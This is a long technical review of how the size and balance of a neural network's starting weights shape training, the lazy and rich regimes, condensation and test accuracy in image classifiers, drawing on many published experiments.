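The two regression experiments exaggerate the problem. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights, making the starting scale ten times larger makes the initial output about a thousand times larger, so the gains at standard scale should be much smaller. The MNIST result after one epoch is mostly evidence of faster training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage is greatest early on, because training shrinks the error from the initial output anyway.

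### When the linear approximation fails

The proof that training reaches the solution nearest the starting weights does not cover cross-entropy, because the weights must grow without limit to bring that loss to zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wide enough network might remain in the lazy regime if training stops at a set accuracy, but they left analysing that case to later work. The approximation also fails when training substantially changes the network's internal features, since the slopes at θ₀ no longer describe the network.

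Even so, trained classifiers can remain close to their starting weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, trained networks with four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured the distance between the starting and final weights. On MNIST, they trained each network until it classified at least 99% of the training data by a wide margin. As the layers grew wider, the distance mostly stayed constant or fell. It was at most about 13 across their main MNIST runs, which used widths from 40 to 5,120 units. Under Glorot initialisation, a single matrix of starting weights between two layers of 5,120 units has a norm of about 72. Most of the final weight norm in the widest networks therefore comes from the starting weights.

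A wide network can keep a large amount of its random starting weight and still make sensible predictions. Nagarajan and Kolter think that staying near the starting weights may help explain why such networks generalise, but they left open whether it is enough to explain it. The distance from the starting weights grew with the amount of training data and with the share of wrong labels, so memorising noise moves the weights farther.

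### Fast wiggles that training leaves behind

Ramasinghe, Macdonald and colleagues (2023), in *How much does Initialization Affect Generalization?*, studied this without assuming that the network is very wide or that its weights barely move. They described the network's output as a sum of waves. Low frequencies make up the smooth part of the output, and high frequencies are rapid wiggles that can fit between the training points.

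The theorem concerns gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The network's output at a point x changes at a rate given by a sum over the training examples, each contributing its error times its tangent-kernel score with x. Because these scores are bounded on the limited region that contains the data, the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma implies that the frequency components of the change shrink towards zero as the frequency rises. For any given speed, however slow, all components above some frequency change more slowly. Very high-frequency components of the initial output should therefore tend to remain.

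The theorem covers practically every architecture in use, but it is weak in other ways. It doesn't specify the frequency at which training becomes slow. It limits only the speed of change at a given moment, and slow changes can add up over a long training run. By the same lemma, the starting function's components also fade at high frequencies, so the theorem alone can't establish that enough of them remains to harm generalisation. For ordinary gradient descent, the argument is only approximate and needs small steps. An earlier version, *How You Start Matters for Generalization* (2022), presented the theorem as the first completely general proof that networks learn low frequencies faster, but the published paper calls it a weak form of that claim.

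Evidence of real damage therefore has to come from experiments. In one set, Ramasinghe and colleagues trained small networks on points spaced one unit apart on the curve sin(πx). A ReLU network with Glorot initialisation recovered the smooth curve. They trained another ReLU network first on the much faster wave sin(10πx), then on the same points. It reached zero training error by adding the slow wave to the fast one. The fast wave repeats exactly five times between neighbouring points, so it has the same value at all of them. Apart from that constant, the training data contained no information about the fast wave, just as the example (1, 0) contained none about the second weight.

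That ReLU network had learned from earlier data, but in another comparison in the set, networks with a bell-shaped activation function were trained from scratch. They ended with a wiggly curve under Glorot initialisation and a smooth one when the starting weights were drawn from N(0, 0.03), which produced fewer high frequencies. A smooth start does not always lead to a smooth fit, though. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained one such network to output a constant before fitting it to the points, so it began without high frequencies. It still acquired them during fitting, because in that network high frequencies trained almost as quickly as low ones.

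For images, they gave networks a start rich in high frequencies by first training them on random labels, as Liu and colleagues had done with ResNet18. They then trained nine architectures on the correct labels of CIFAR-10 and two other image sets, five times per setting and without data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). They also trained three of the nine on ImageNet. Every network reached 100% training accuracy. For those three architectures, the test accuracies were:

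| Model | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, after random labels | ImageNet, random start | ImageNet, after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 88.24% | 71.55% | 68.19% | 55.48% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.44% | 68.99% | 66.93% | 49.17% |
| ConvMixer | 86.72% | 49.33% | 74.19% | 45.68% |

Across all nine models, the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 5.8 points for DenseNet to 37.4 for ConvMixer. To check whether any training on wrong labels would cause such a drop, Ramasinghe and colleagues first trained two of the models on swapped labels, which appears to mean that whole classes traded names. After retraining on the correct labels, ResNet-18 scored 82.91% and ConvMixer 85.27%, close to their results when trained from random weights. So wrong labels do little harm when they still follow the content of the images.

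The control provides weaker evidence about frequency. Memorising random labels made the outputs more sensitive to small changes in the pixels, which is consistent with higher frequencies, but Ramasinghe and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it also changed the weights in other harmful ways. The image experiments extend Liu and colleagues' finding to more architectures, but they don't show that ordinary random starting weights contain enough high-frequency content to reduce accuracy. The ReLU network that recovered the smooth sine curve suggests that they often contain too little to do so.

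## How does the size of the starting weights change what a network learns?

Large starting weights let a network fit its training data through tiny adjustments, so the features it computes stay close to their random starting form. Small starting weights have to grow many times over, and the features change as the weights grow. Both kinds of network can reach zero training error, but they usually learn different functions, and which function generalises better depends on the task.

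### Why large weights hardly need to move

The first-order approximation, which treats a network as a linear model, holds as long as the slopes of the network's output with respect to its weights stay close to their starting values. They stay close throughout training in the lazy regime but change substantially in the rich regime.

A model with two weights, u and v, can produce both regimes. Its output is (u² − v²)·x, and it trains on a single example, x = 1, y = 1. Both weights start at α, so the output starts at zero. At x = 1, the slope of the output is 2u with respect to u and −2v with respect to v.

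- With α = 10, the slopes are 20 and −20. Raising u to 10.025 and lowering v to 9.975 is enough to fit the example. The slopes change by only 0.25%, so the linear approximation is almost exact.
- With α = 0.1, the slopes are 0.2 and −0.2. By the end of training u has grown tenfold to about 1, v has shrunk tenfold to about 0.01, and the linear approximation has failed completely.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, derived a general test. Training is lazy when the loss falls by a large fraction while the slopes change by only a small one. For squared error, it is enough that this ratio is far below 1:

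initial error × curvature of the output / (slope of the output)²

Curvature is how fast the slopes change as the weights move. In the two-weight model, the ratio is 1/(4α²), which is 0.0025 for α = 10 and 25 for α = 0.1.

Multiplying a model's output by a constant c multiplies both the slope and the curvature by c, so the ratio of the curvature to the square of the slope falls in proportion to 1/c. Chizat and colleagues proved that the distance the weights move falls in the same proportion for almost any smooth model, not just neural networks. The output has to start at or near zero, because otherwise the multiplier would also enlarge the initial error. One way to ensure this is antisymmetric initialisation, which subtracts one copy of the network from another.

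Larger starting weights have a similar effect. In a ReLU network with L layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every weight by α multiplies the output by α^L. Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) observed a consequence of this in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*. The larger they made the starting scale of a network's first layer, the smaller its gradients were relative to its weights during training.

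### When scaling the weights equals scaling the output

The two kinds of scaling are exactly equivalent only if the learning rate changes as well. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, proved this for ReLU-type networks without biases by comparing two set-ups:

| | Starting weights | Output multiplier | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled output | W | α^L | η |
| Scaled weights | αW | 1 | α²η |

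At every step of gradient descent, the weights in the second set-up are α times those in the first, and both networks compute the same function.

Suppose a network with output v·w·x trains on one example, x = 1 and y = 2, and α = 2. In the first set-up, both weights start at 0.5 and the output is multiplied by 4, which makes it 1. The slope of the loss with respect to w is −2, so a learning rate of 0.01 moves w to 0.52. In the second set-up, both weights start at 1 and there is no multiplier, so the output is also 1. The slope is now −1, and a learning rate of 0.04 moves w to 1.04, twice its value in the first set-up. If the learning rate had stayed at 0.01, w would have reached only 1.01.

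Enlarging the starting weights without changing the learning rate therefore changes two things at once. The second change would affect only the speed of training if the steps were infinitely small, but with ordinary steps and a fixed number of epochs, it can also affect how well the network fits its data and which solution it reaches.

The proof covers plain gradient descent. With weight decay, the match also requires dividing the decay strength by α². Adam would need a learning rate of about αη instead of α²η, because the size of its steps hardly depends on the gradient's size.

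### How width enters

Wide networks can be lazy even if no single weight is large. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of m hidden units, multiplies the sum by 1/√m, and has to change its final output by 1. If every unit's output changes by a small amount in the right direction, the final output changes by about √m times that amount. Each unit's output therefore needs to change by only about 1/√m, or 0.01 in a layer of 10,000 units. If the multiplier is 1/m, each unit's output has to change by about 1 at any width.

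Glorot and He initialisation correspond to the 1/√m case, so the networks they produce become lazier as they get wider. The smaller output weights of μP correspond to 1/m. Chizat and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer under both scalings, on artificial data with 100 inputs. In wide networks, the test loss was high with 1/√m but stayed fairly close to zero with 1/m. They add that wide networks that perform well in practice are still far from the fully lazy limit.

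Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found that the starting scale at which a network's behaviour switches can depend on its width. Their two-layer network, which had no activation function, had to fill in a 10 × 10 table of numbers from 60 of its entries. Every row of the table was a multiple of the same row. The behaviour switched where α²k was about 1, with α the starting scale and k the width. Far above that value, the 40 missing entries kept the random values that the starting weights had given them. Far below it, the network recovered the pattern. The switch is therefore at a starting scale of about 0.1 for a width of 100, and about 0.01 for a width of 10,000.

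### Two perfect fits from one model

The clearest account of what the starting scale does to the final function comes from a model that Woodworth and colleagues solved exactly. It makes the prediction β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, as linear regression does, but builds each coefficient from two weights:

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

All the weights start at α. The slope for each weight is proportional to the weight itself, so weights grow or shrink by percentages and not by fixed amounts. With one training example and very small steps, the coefficients follow

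βᵢ = α²(e^(s·xᵢ) − e^(−s·xᵢ))

where s builds up from zero until the model fits the example. For x = (1, 2) and y = 2, every pair with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 is a perfect fit, and the starting scale decides which one training reaches:

| Starting scale α | β₁ | β₂ | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 1.200 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 0.800 | 1.197 |
| 0.3 | 0.253 | 0.873 | 0.827 | 1.127 |
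| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 0.915 | 1.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 1.005 |

With a large α, s stays small and the exponentials are nearly linear, so the coefficients grow in proportion to the inputs, 1 to 2, which gives (0.4, 0.8). With a small α, s has to become large, and β₂ grows like e^(2s) while β₁ grows only like e^s. By the time β₂ is close to 1 and the network fits the example, β₁ is still close to zero.

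The large start ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares, just as linear regression from zero does. The small start approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set many coefficients to zero. For any α in between, Woodworth and colleagues proved that training minimises a penalty Q among all perfect fits:

Q(β) = α² · Σ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

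For small z, q is about z²/4, so the penalty is roughly quadratic when α is large. For large z, q grows roughly like |z| · log|z|, and as α shrinks, the ranking of solutions depends more and more on their absolute values. Q results from the way the weights grow during training and is not a term added to the loss. It also differs from the distance to the starting weights, although choosing the perfect fit nearest to those weights would give the same solutions when α is very large or very small.

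A moderately large α is enough to reach the first extreme, but the second can require an exponentially small one. Changing the example to x = (1, 1.1), y = 1.1 makes the two coefficients grow at almost the same rate. The smallest sum of absolute values is still at (0, 1), but α = 0.01 gives about (0.32, 0.71). Bringing β₁ down to 0.01 takes an α of about 10⁻¹¹, and training from there would be very slow. In models of the same type with three or more layers, α needs to be only polynomially small, so ordinary starting scales come closer to the second extreme.

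The relative sizes of the starting weights matter only if the weights are large enough. If the weights behind β₁ start twice as large as those behind β₂, the large-α answer to the original example moves from (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 0.5), but the small-α answer still approaches (0, 1).

### When each fit generalises better

The small start gets the rule right if the true rule is (0, 1), where only the second input matters, and the large start gets it right if the true rule is (0.4, 0.8). For uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, choosing the wrong one of these two rules gives a squared error of 0.2 in either case.

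In high dimensions the difference can be much larger. Woodworth and colleagues considered a rule that uses only r of d inputs. The fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values generalises well with on the order of r · log d examples, while the fit with the smallest sum of squares needs on the order of d. With 1,000 inputs of which five matter, r · log d is about 35. In their simulations, only an extremely small α generalised well near the minimum number of examples, but slightly more data allowed a much larger α.

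These simulations favour small starting weights by design, because most of the true coefficients are zero. When the true coefficients are instead drawn independently from one bell curve, as in Advani and Saxe's teacher model, the least-squares fit is the best possible estimate from noise-free data.

The size of the starting weights also affects which function a ReLU network learns. Woodworth and colleagues trained networks with one input and 10,000 hidden units on a few points. Networks with small starting weights joined neighbouring points with straight lines, while those with large ones learned smooth curves whose shape depended on how the starting scale was divided between the layers. Straight lines are the better guess if the true function has sharp corners, and smooth curves are better if it has none. In image classification, fully lazy training tends to do worse, but Yeom and colleagues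 found that very small starting scales can also hurt performance.

### Condensation

Small starting weights also make many hidden units point in the same direction. A unit's direction is given by the relative sizes and signs of its incoming weights, and in a ReLU network without biases it determines which inputs activate the unit. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses "condensation" for the tendency of the units' incoming weight vectors to gather at a few isolated directions during training.

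Units cluster in the same directions because a network with tiny weights outputs almost zero for every input. At first, its errors therefore depend only on the labels, and no unit affects what another learns. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) explains that all units in a layer obey the same equation of motion. If that equation has only a few stable directions and the layer has many units, many of them must end up sharing a direction.

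The same update also changes the direction of small weights more than that of large ones. Suppose training adds 0.5 to both incoming weights of a unit. If the weights start at (0.01, 0.03), they move to (0.51, 0.53), and their angle falls from 72° to 46°. If they start at (1, 3), which has the same angle, they move to (1.5, 3.5), and the angle falls only to 67°.

Random initialisation makes the units different, and condensation partly undoes this by aligning their weights. ReLU units whose weights point in the same direction add up to one larger unit, so a wide condensed network can be as simple as a narrow one. *On the dynamics of three-layer neural networks* (2024) describes such networks as using fewer effective neurons.

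Chizat and colleagues give an example where this simplicity helps. They used a teacher network with three ReLU units to label 15 points in a plane, then trained a student network with 20 units to reproduce the labels. When the starting weights were small, the student's units moved to the teacher's directions. With large starting weights, the student still fitted the points, but its units barely moved and did not find those directions. In a version with 100 inputs, 50 student units and 1,000 examples, the test loss rose with the scale of the starting weights until it levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. The task suits condensation, though, because the teacher has only three units.

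Condensation can do harm when the few directions are slightly wrong. Yeom and colleagues analysed a two-class problem in which each unit first turns towards the average of the training examples in one class. The smaller the starting weights, the more exactly the unit lines up with that average. But the average of a limited sample differs from the true centre of the class, so a network that starts with very small weights can fit the sampling error. They call this over-alignment. It disappears when data are abundant, because the sample average is then close to the true centre.

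Small starting weights are not the only route to condensation. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) compares three runs of a two-layer ReLU network on a target with four training points:

| Starting weights | Weight decay | Fit to the data | Condensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | Slower | Yes, two main groups of units |
| Large | 0.001 | Within a few hundred updates | Yes, but long after the fit |
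| Large | None | Fast | No |

Stopping the second run as soon as it fitted the data would have left it without the condensed features.

### The balance between layers

Two networks with the same initial output can also learn differently because of how the starting scale is divided among their layers. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, began with the simplest case, a network with one hidden unit and no activation function. Its output is a·(w·x), where w holds the incoming weights and a is the outgoing weight. When the steps are very small, one quantity never changes during training:

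δ = η_w · a² − η_a · ‖w‖²

Any training step changes η_w · a² and η_a · ‖w‖² by equal amounts, where η_w and η_a are the learning rates of the two layers and ‖w‖ is the norm of the incoming weights.

Suppose the only input is x = 1, the correct output is 2, the initial output is 1, and the learning rates are equal. If both weights start at 1, δ is zero and both grow to 1.41. The slopes also grow by 41%, which is rich behaviour. If a starts at 10 and w at 0.1, δ is about 100, and training doubles w but leaves a almost unchanged. The output's slope with respect to w is a, so it hardly changes, and the network is lazy even though one of its weights has doubled.

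Kunin and colleagues call an initialisation upstream when δ is positive, because the earlier layer then learns faster, and downstream when δ is negative. With several inputs, a strongly downstream network first fits the data as well as it can without turning w. It turns w towards the right direction only later, and slowly, so a lazy phase comes before a rich one.

These effects depend on the activation function. In a ReLU network, a unit with small incoming weights and a large outgoing weight can change direction quickly, which changes the inputs it responds to. An upstream start can therefore produce fast feature learning even when the weights move very little. In a strongly downstream start, the units keep their directions and change only in size. Kunin and colleagues varied both the overall scale and the balance in a teacher-student task with 100 inputs, and found the lowest test loss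 with a small overall scale and an upstream balance.

Standard initialisation is downstream by this measure. In a network with one input, 1,000 hidden units and one output, where each layer has a starting variance of 1/n_in, the average square is 1 for a hidden unit's incoming weight and 0.001 for its outgoing weight. With both learning rates equal to 1, δ is therefore about −1, which fits the finding that wide networks with standard scaling become lazy. μP reduces the average square of the outgoing weight to 0.000001 and sets the learning rates to 1,000 for incoming weights and 0.001 for outgoing weights. Both terms of δ then average 0.001, so the network is balanced.

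Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (*From Lazy to Rich*, 2024) solved the same problem for two-layer linear networks with many units and outputs. A balanced network learns the strongest patterns in the data first. If one pattern is three times as strong as another and the network starts with both at a strength of 0.001, then by their formula it is halfway to learning the stronger pattern after 1.3 units of time and the weaker one after 3.5. A strongly unbalanced network learns both at the same pace. Learning strong patterns first can help generalisation if training stops before the network fits weaker patterns that are mostly noise.

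In their model, however, the balance does not affect the predictions once training is complete, because the data allow only one perfect fit. It instead determines which layer holds the learned features. Layers that start with small weights become specific to the task, while those that start with large weights stay generic. Dominé and colleagues show that this affects later learning. They trained networks on a hierarchy of living things, then taught them a new property of one item by adjusting only the weights for that property. Networks that had started balanced or with larger weights in the second layer extended the property to related items, but those that had started with larger weights in the first layer did not.

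## How much does the starting scale change the test accuracy of image classifiers, and is smaller always better?

Atiya and Ji (1997), in *How initial conditions affect generalization performance in large networks*, argued that the starting weights affect generalisation, as network size and weight decay were already known to do. They proposed that the starting weights guide gradient descent to particular regions of weight space, and that small ones tend to give simpler networks. Later experiments on image classifiers confirm that very large starting weights can ruin test accuracy. But accuracy can also fall when the scale is too small, and some networks do best in the lazy regime.

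### Perfect training accuracy, chance test accuracy

Mehta and colleagues produced the most extreme failure with a small network that had one hidden layer of 1,024 units, no biases and a sine activation. They drew the first layer's weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and left the second layer at Glorot's scale. They trained the network with plain SGD, without weight decay or dropout, until it classified every training image correctly. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same format with 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits).

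On all three data sets, test accuracy fell as σ rose, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. At large scales, test accuracy dropped to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Mehta and colleagues call this extreme memorisation. One of the settings that produced it was a σ of 1, far above the value of about 0.022 that Glorot's rule would give this layer on CIFAR-10.

Larger weights also make each update smaller relative to the weights, so a badly chosen learning rate might have caused the collapse. To check this, Mehta and colleagues kept σ at 1 and varied the first layer's learning rate. The network memorised the training data across a wide range of rates, until the rate was too high for the network to fit the data. A four-layer version also memorised the data.

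### Why training on one image teaches nothing about another

When the first layer starts large, its weights barely move, so the hidden layer acts as a fixed set of random features. If each unit also has a random bias, the average product of the features of two images x and x′ is proportional to

exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2)

This is a Gaussian kernel of width 1/σ. Images much closer together than 1/σ get nearly the same features, and images much farther apart get unrelated ones. For two images a distance of 10 apart, the kernel equals 0.995 when σ is 0.01, 0.61 when σ is 0.1, and about 2 × 10⁻²² when σ is 1.

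Mehta and colleagues also state a bound of this form for the bias-free network they trained. As printed, the bound fails for two inputs that are nearly negatives of each other, but holds for images with no negative pixel values.

When the product of two images' features is zero, the features are orthogonal. The slope of the loss for an output weight is the error times the feature attached to that weight, so a training step on image A changes the output for image C by

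−learning rate × error on A × (features of A · features of C)

With orthogonal features, this change is zero. The network can still learn each training image separately, but a test image has nothing in common with any of them, so its output stays close to its random starting value. The deep chaotic networks in Xiao's experiments failed similarly, although there the images drifted apart layer by layer.

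A sine unit with large incoming weights also oscillates very rapidly as its input changes. The collapse therefore fits Ramasinghe and colleagues' account that very high frequencies in the starting function remain after training.

### Gradient alignment and the milder failure of ReLU networks

If this explanation is right, images of the same class should produce gradients that agree when the network generalises and disagree when it memorises. Mehta and colleagues measured the agreement as

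alignment = (average of gᵢ · gⱼ over all pairs of images) / (average length of the gradients)²

where gᵢ is the gradient from image i. They computed it within each class and then averaged over the classes. Two identical gradients have an alignment of 1 and two orthogonal ones an alignment of 0. Length matters as well: (3, 0) and (1, 0) point the same way, but their alignment is 3/2², or 0.75.

Alignment and test accuracy both fell as σ rose on all three data sets. A similar measure based on the hidden features was higher in convolutional networks than in the two-layer network, and it dropped when Mehta and colleagues shuffled the labels. These results are correlations, since the researchers did not change alignment by itself to see whether test accuracy followed.

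The kernel argument doesn't carry over directly to ReLU. Multiplying the first-layer weights of a bias-free ReLU network by 100 multiplies its outputs by 100, so every initial prediction stays the same. Test accuracy still dropped as σ grew, but it levelled off above chance.

Mehta and colleagues trace this drop to the loss function. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss for each output is the predicted probability minus the target (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others). In a ten-class network with tiny outputs, every picture of a cat gives the same slopes, −0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for each other class.

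When its outputs are huge, an untrained network puts effectively all its probability on one random class. If it classifies a cat as a dog, the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs is −1 for "cat" and +1 for "dog". If it classifies another cat as a truck, the gradient is −1 for "cat" and +1 for "truck". The alignment of these two gradients is only 0.5, and a cat classified correctly gives no gradient. Mehta and colleagues suggest dividing the outputs by a number that grows with the starting scale or, for squared error, enlarging the targets to match.

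Smaller starting weights gave higher alignment, but Mehta and colleagues noticed that below a certain scale this no longer seemed to help generalisation. They left very small scales to later work.

### An optimum in the middle

Yeom and colleagues explored that range with much larger networks: VGG19 and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers. They multiplied each network's output by a constant c and divided the learning rate by c, so a smaller c meant richer training. For each combination of c and learning rate, they trained three networks with different seeds for 80 epochs. They kept only the combinations in which all three networks passed 99% training accuracy.

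All four architectures did best at an intermediate starting scale c, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In one CIFAR-100 comparison, the best test accuracy was 53.57% with the default c of 1, even after tuning the learning rate, and 59.76% with a c of 1/16. Accuracy fell when c was reduced further. Lack of training time doesn't explain this drop, because the networks had already passed their best test accuracy and further training only made them overfit.

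The accuracies are the highest each network reached during training, so the stopping point depended partly on the test images. In one check, Yeom and colleagues instead chose the stopping point for a ResNet-18 by its loss on separate validation images, and the best c stayed the same.

Choosing the right c mattered more on harder data. Yeom and colleagues varied the difficulty by generating images of ten dog breeds with BigGAN, a network that turns lists of random numbers into pictures. Setting some of the numbers to zero made the pictures less varied. They trained on 8,000 images generated with 32, 64 or 128 numbers left nonzero, and the gap between the best c and the others widened as the images became more varied.

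These experiments changed the output multiplier, not the starting weights. In a bias-free ReLU network with four layers of weights, a multiplier of 1/16 is equivalent to halving every starting weight, if the learning rate is adjusted to match. But VGG19 used batch normalisation, as ResNets normally do. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's signal to a standard size, so halving the weights just before this step doesn't change the output and mainly affects how fast those weights change direction during training. The results therefore don't show that these networks would gain six points from smaller starting weights.

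Training also used no momentum, weight decay, data augmentation or learning-rate schedule. Whether the starting scale matters at all can depend on such details, as Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found when they compared optimisers on ResNets.

### Over-alignment against over-fitting

Yeom and colleagues explain the optimal starting scale as a trade-off between over-fitting and over-alignment, in which units line up too closely with a class's sample average. In the two-layer ReLU network they analysed, the units that respond to one class end up acting like a single linear predictor. The predictor's direction stays within a cone around the sample average, and the cone widens as the starting scale grows.

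Suppose the sample average points 20° away from the true centre of the class. If the cone extends 5° from its axis, even the best direction inside it is 15° from the true centre because of over-alignment. If the cone extends 40°, it contains the true centre and over-alignment disappears, but the predictor could be as far as 60° away. Yeom and colleagues define over-fitting as the extra error when the predictor misses the best direction in its cone.

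The geometry alone doesn't guarantee that an intermediate starting scale is best, because a wider cone makes the right direction available but training still has to find it. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the total error. One part of that limit falls and another rises as the starting scale grows, but the true error could behave differently. More direct evidence comes from simulations with 50 training points in 128 dimensions, where the measured error was lowest at an intermediate starting scale.

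The theorem also makes strong assumptions. It requires infinitely small training steps and small starting weights. The inner product of any two training examples must also be positive if they belong to the same class and negative if they don't. Raw photographs can't meet this last condition, because pixel values are never negative.

Minimising the upper limit predicts that, for larger networks, the best multiplier should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/(n²h), where n is the number of training examples and h is the width. Experiments with five-layer convolutional networks closely matched this prediction. If the rule holds more widely, halving the training set would quadruple the best multiplier, so networks trained on small data sets would do best with less feature learning than those trained on large ones.

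### Stopping in the accuracy well

With very small starting weights, a network's measured accuracy also depends heavily on when training stops. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from progressively smaller starting weights. Training and test accuracy rose quickly, dropped sharply, and recovered only much later.

The early rise in accuracy happened while the loss hardly changed. A classifier chooses the class with the largest output, so outputs of 0.0002 for "cat" and 0.0001 for "dog" classify a cat correctly but barely reduce the loss. Then the fastest-growing patterns dominate. In a ReLU network on MNIST, fewer hidden units contributed at this point and the predictions concentrated on fewer classes. Accuracy recovered as the loss began to fall and the network learned the remaining patterns.

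Gusev and colleagues saw the drop with SGD, with momentum and, more weakly, with Adam. A linear classifier with a single layer of weights instead improved steadily from the same kind of start. An experimenter who stops every run after the same small number of epochs could stop a small-scale network before it recovers from the drop, and mistake slow training for poor generalisation. Yeom and colleagues' requirement of 99% training accuracy guards against this.

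### Networks that do better when lazy

For some networks, even moderately rich training is worse than lazy training. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varied an output multiplier over 11 orders of magnitude and subtracted each network's initial output. They trained on 10,000 images at a time, sorted into two classes, and repeated the runs from 10 to 20 random starts. Which regime gave the lower test error depended on both the architecture and the data:

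| Network | Training data | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST digits | Lazy |
| Fully connected | EMNIST (handwritten letters) | Lazy |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Lazy |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Lazy |
| Fully connected | MNIST, reduced to ten numbers per image | Rich, by a small margin |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Rich |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | Unclear; best at an intermediate scale |

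A fully connected network links every unit to every unit in the next layer, while a convolutional network applies the same small filter across the image. Chizat and colleagues also found that a convolutional network did better on CIFAR-10 outside the lazy regime. On Fashion-MNIST, lazy training of the fully connected network still did better when Geiger and colleagues averaged the outputs of 20 networks, so unlucky starting weights don't explain its advantage. Test error also rose greatly at extremely small multipliers.

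Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* that this happens because rich training tends to produce sparse, condensed features. These help if only a few directions in the input matter, but they hurt if the right answer changes smoothly, or not at all, along many directions.

In a simple example, the inputs lie on a circle and the correct output is the same everywhere. Four equally weighted ReLU units pointing in evenly spaced directions give an output that varies by 41% around the circle. Eight units reduce the variation to about 8%, and a very large number make the output almost constant. A network that uses only a few directions can match the training points and still be bumpy between them.

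Petrini and colleagues worked out how quickly the error falls as the number of training points n grows, for a network with one hidden layer and inputs on a sphere in d dimensions. For very smooth target functions, the error falls as n^(−β), with

β (lazy) = 2d/(d − 1) and β (rich) = (d + 2)/(d − 1)

In five dimensions, these exponents are 2.5 and 1.75. Ten times as much data would divide the error by about 316 in the lazy regime and 56 in the rich one. For sufficiently rough functions, the two exponents are equal. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but simulations supported it. Most of the analysis uses a penalty on the weights to produce the sparse features, but very small starting weights gave similarly sparse solutions without one.

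Images may be a smooth problem of this kind, because slightly stretching or bending a photograph rarely changes what it shows. Petrini and colleagues deformed test images so that each pixel moved by about one position, and compared the change in the output with the change caused by random noise of the same size. In the lazy regime, fully connected networks were less sensitive to the deformations on all three image sets tested, and they also had lower test errors.

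This makes the explanation plausible for fully connected networks, but it doesn't settle why convolutional networks benefit from learning features. Petrini and colleagues point out that many of the best architectures are not stable to deformations before training and become more stable as they learn, which counts against the idea that convolutional networks' built-in structure supplies the smoothness from the start.

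Lazy training can also help when the data change over time. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) found that networks with stronger feature learning forgot more of what they had learned earlier.

The amount of feature learning is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured how much the neural tangent kernel changed while a convolutional network learned CIFAR-10. This measure did not distinguish a network trained on the correct labels from one trained on shuffled labels, from which a network learns nothing useful about new images. They also compared trained networks with their fixed-kernel versions. On artificial functions that build up step by step from a few inputs, the trained network was better by orders of magnitude with more than about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10,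 a wide ResNet and its fixed kernel performed about equally well up to roughly 10,000 training images.

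## When does further training erase the effect of a bad start?

Training for longer is not always enough. In the largest study, image classifiers trained with plain SGD at a low learning rate still showed the effect of the scale of their initial weights after 5,000 epochs. Adam removed most of the effect within 300 epochs, and so did SGD with a higher learning rate and weight decay. On some tasks the effect disappears without any change to the training settings, but only long after the network has fitted its training data. Researchers call this late improvement in generalisation grokking.

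### Twenty-five starting scales and five optimisers

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues measured what they call initialisation memory. They trained the same network from many starting scales, averaged the test accuracy at each scale, and took the gap between the best and worst averages. A gap of zero means training has erased the effect of scale on accuracy.

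The study trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer image classifier with batch normalisation, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and used 10,000 more for validation. The starting weights had a variance of σ²/n_in, and σ took 25 values from 0.1 to 2.5. A σ of 1 is a common default, and He initialisation corresponds to about 1.4.

Das and colleagues combined these scales with five batch sizes, from 16 to 256, and five optimisers:

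- plain SGD
- SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next
- Adam
- AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient
- Muon, a newer method that evens out each layer's update across directions

With ten seeds for each combination, this came to 6,250 networks. Each seed determined both the starting weights and the order of the data. Every run lasted 300 epochs and began with a learning rate of 0.001, which is low for SGD.

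With plain SGD and a batch size of 128, the networks reached at least 99.5% training accuracy from every scale, but their test accuracy fell steadily as σ rose:

| σ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 85.0% | 72.7% | 67.5% | 62.0% | 58.6% |

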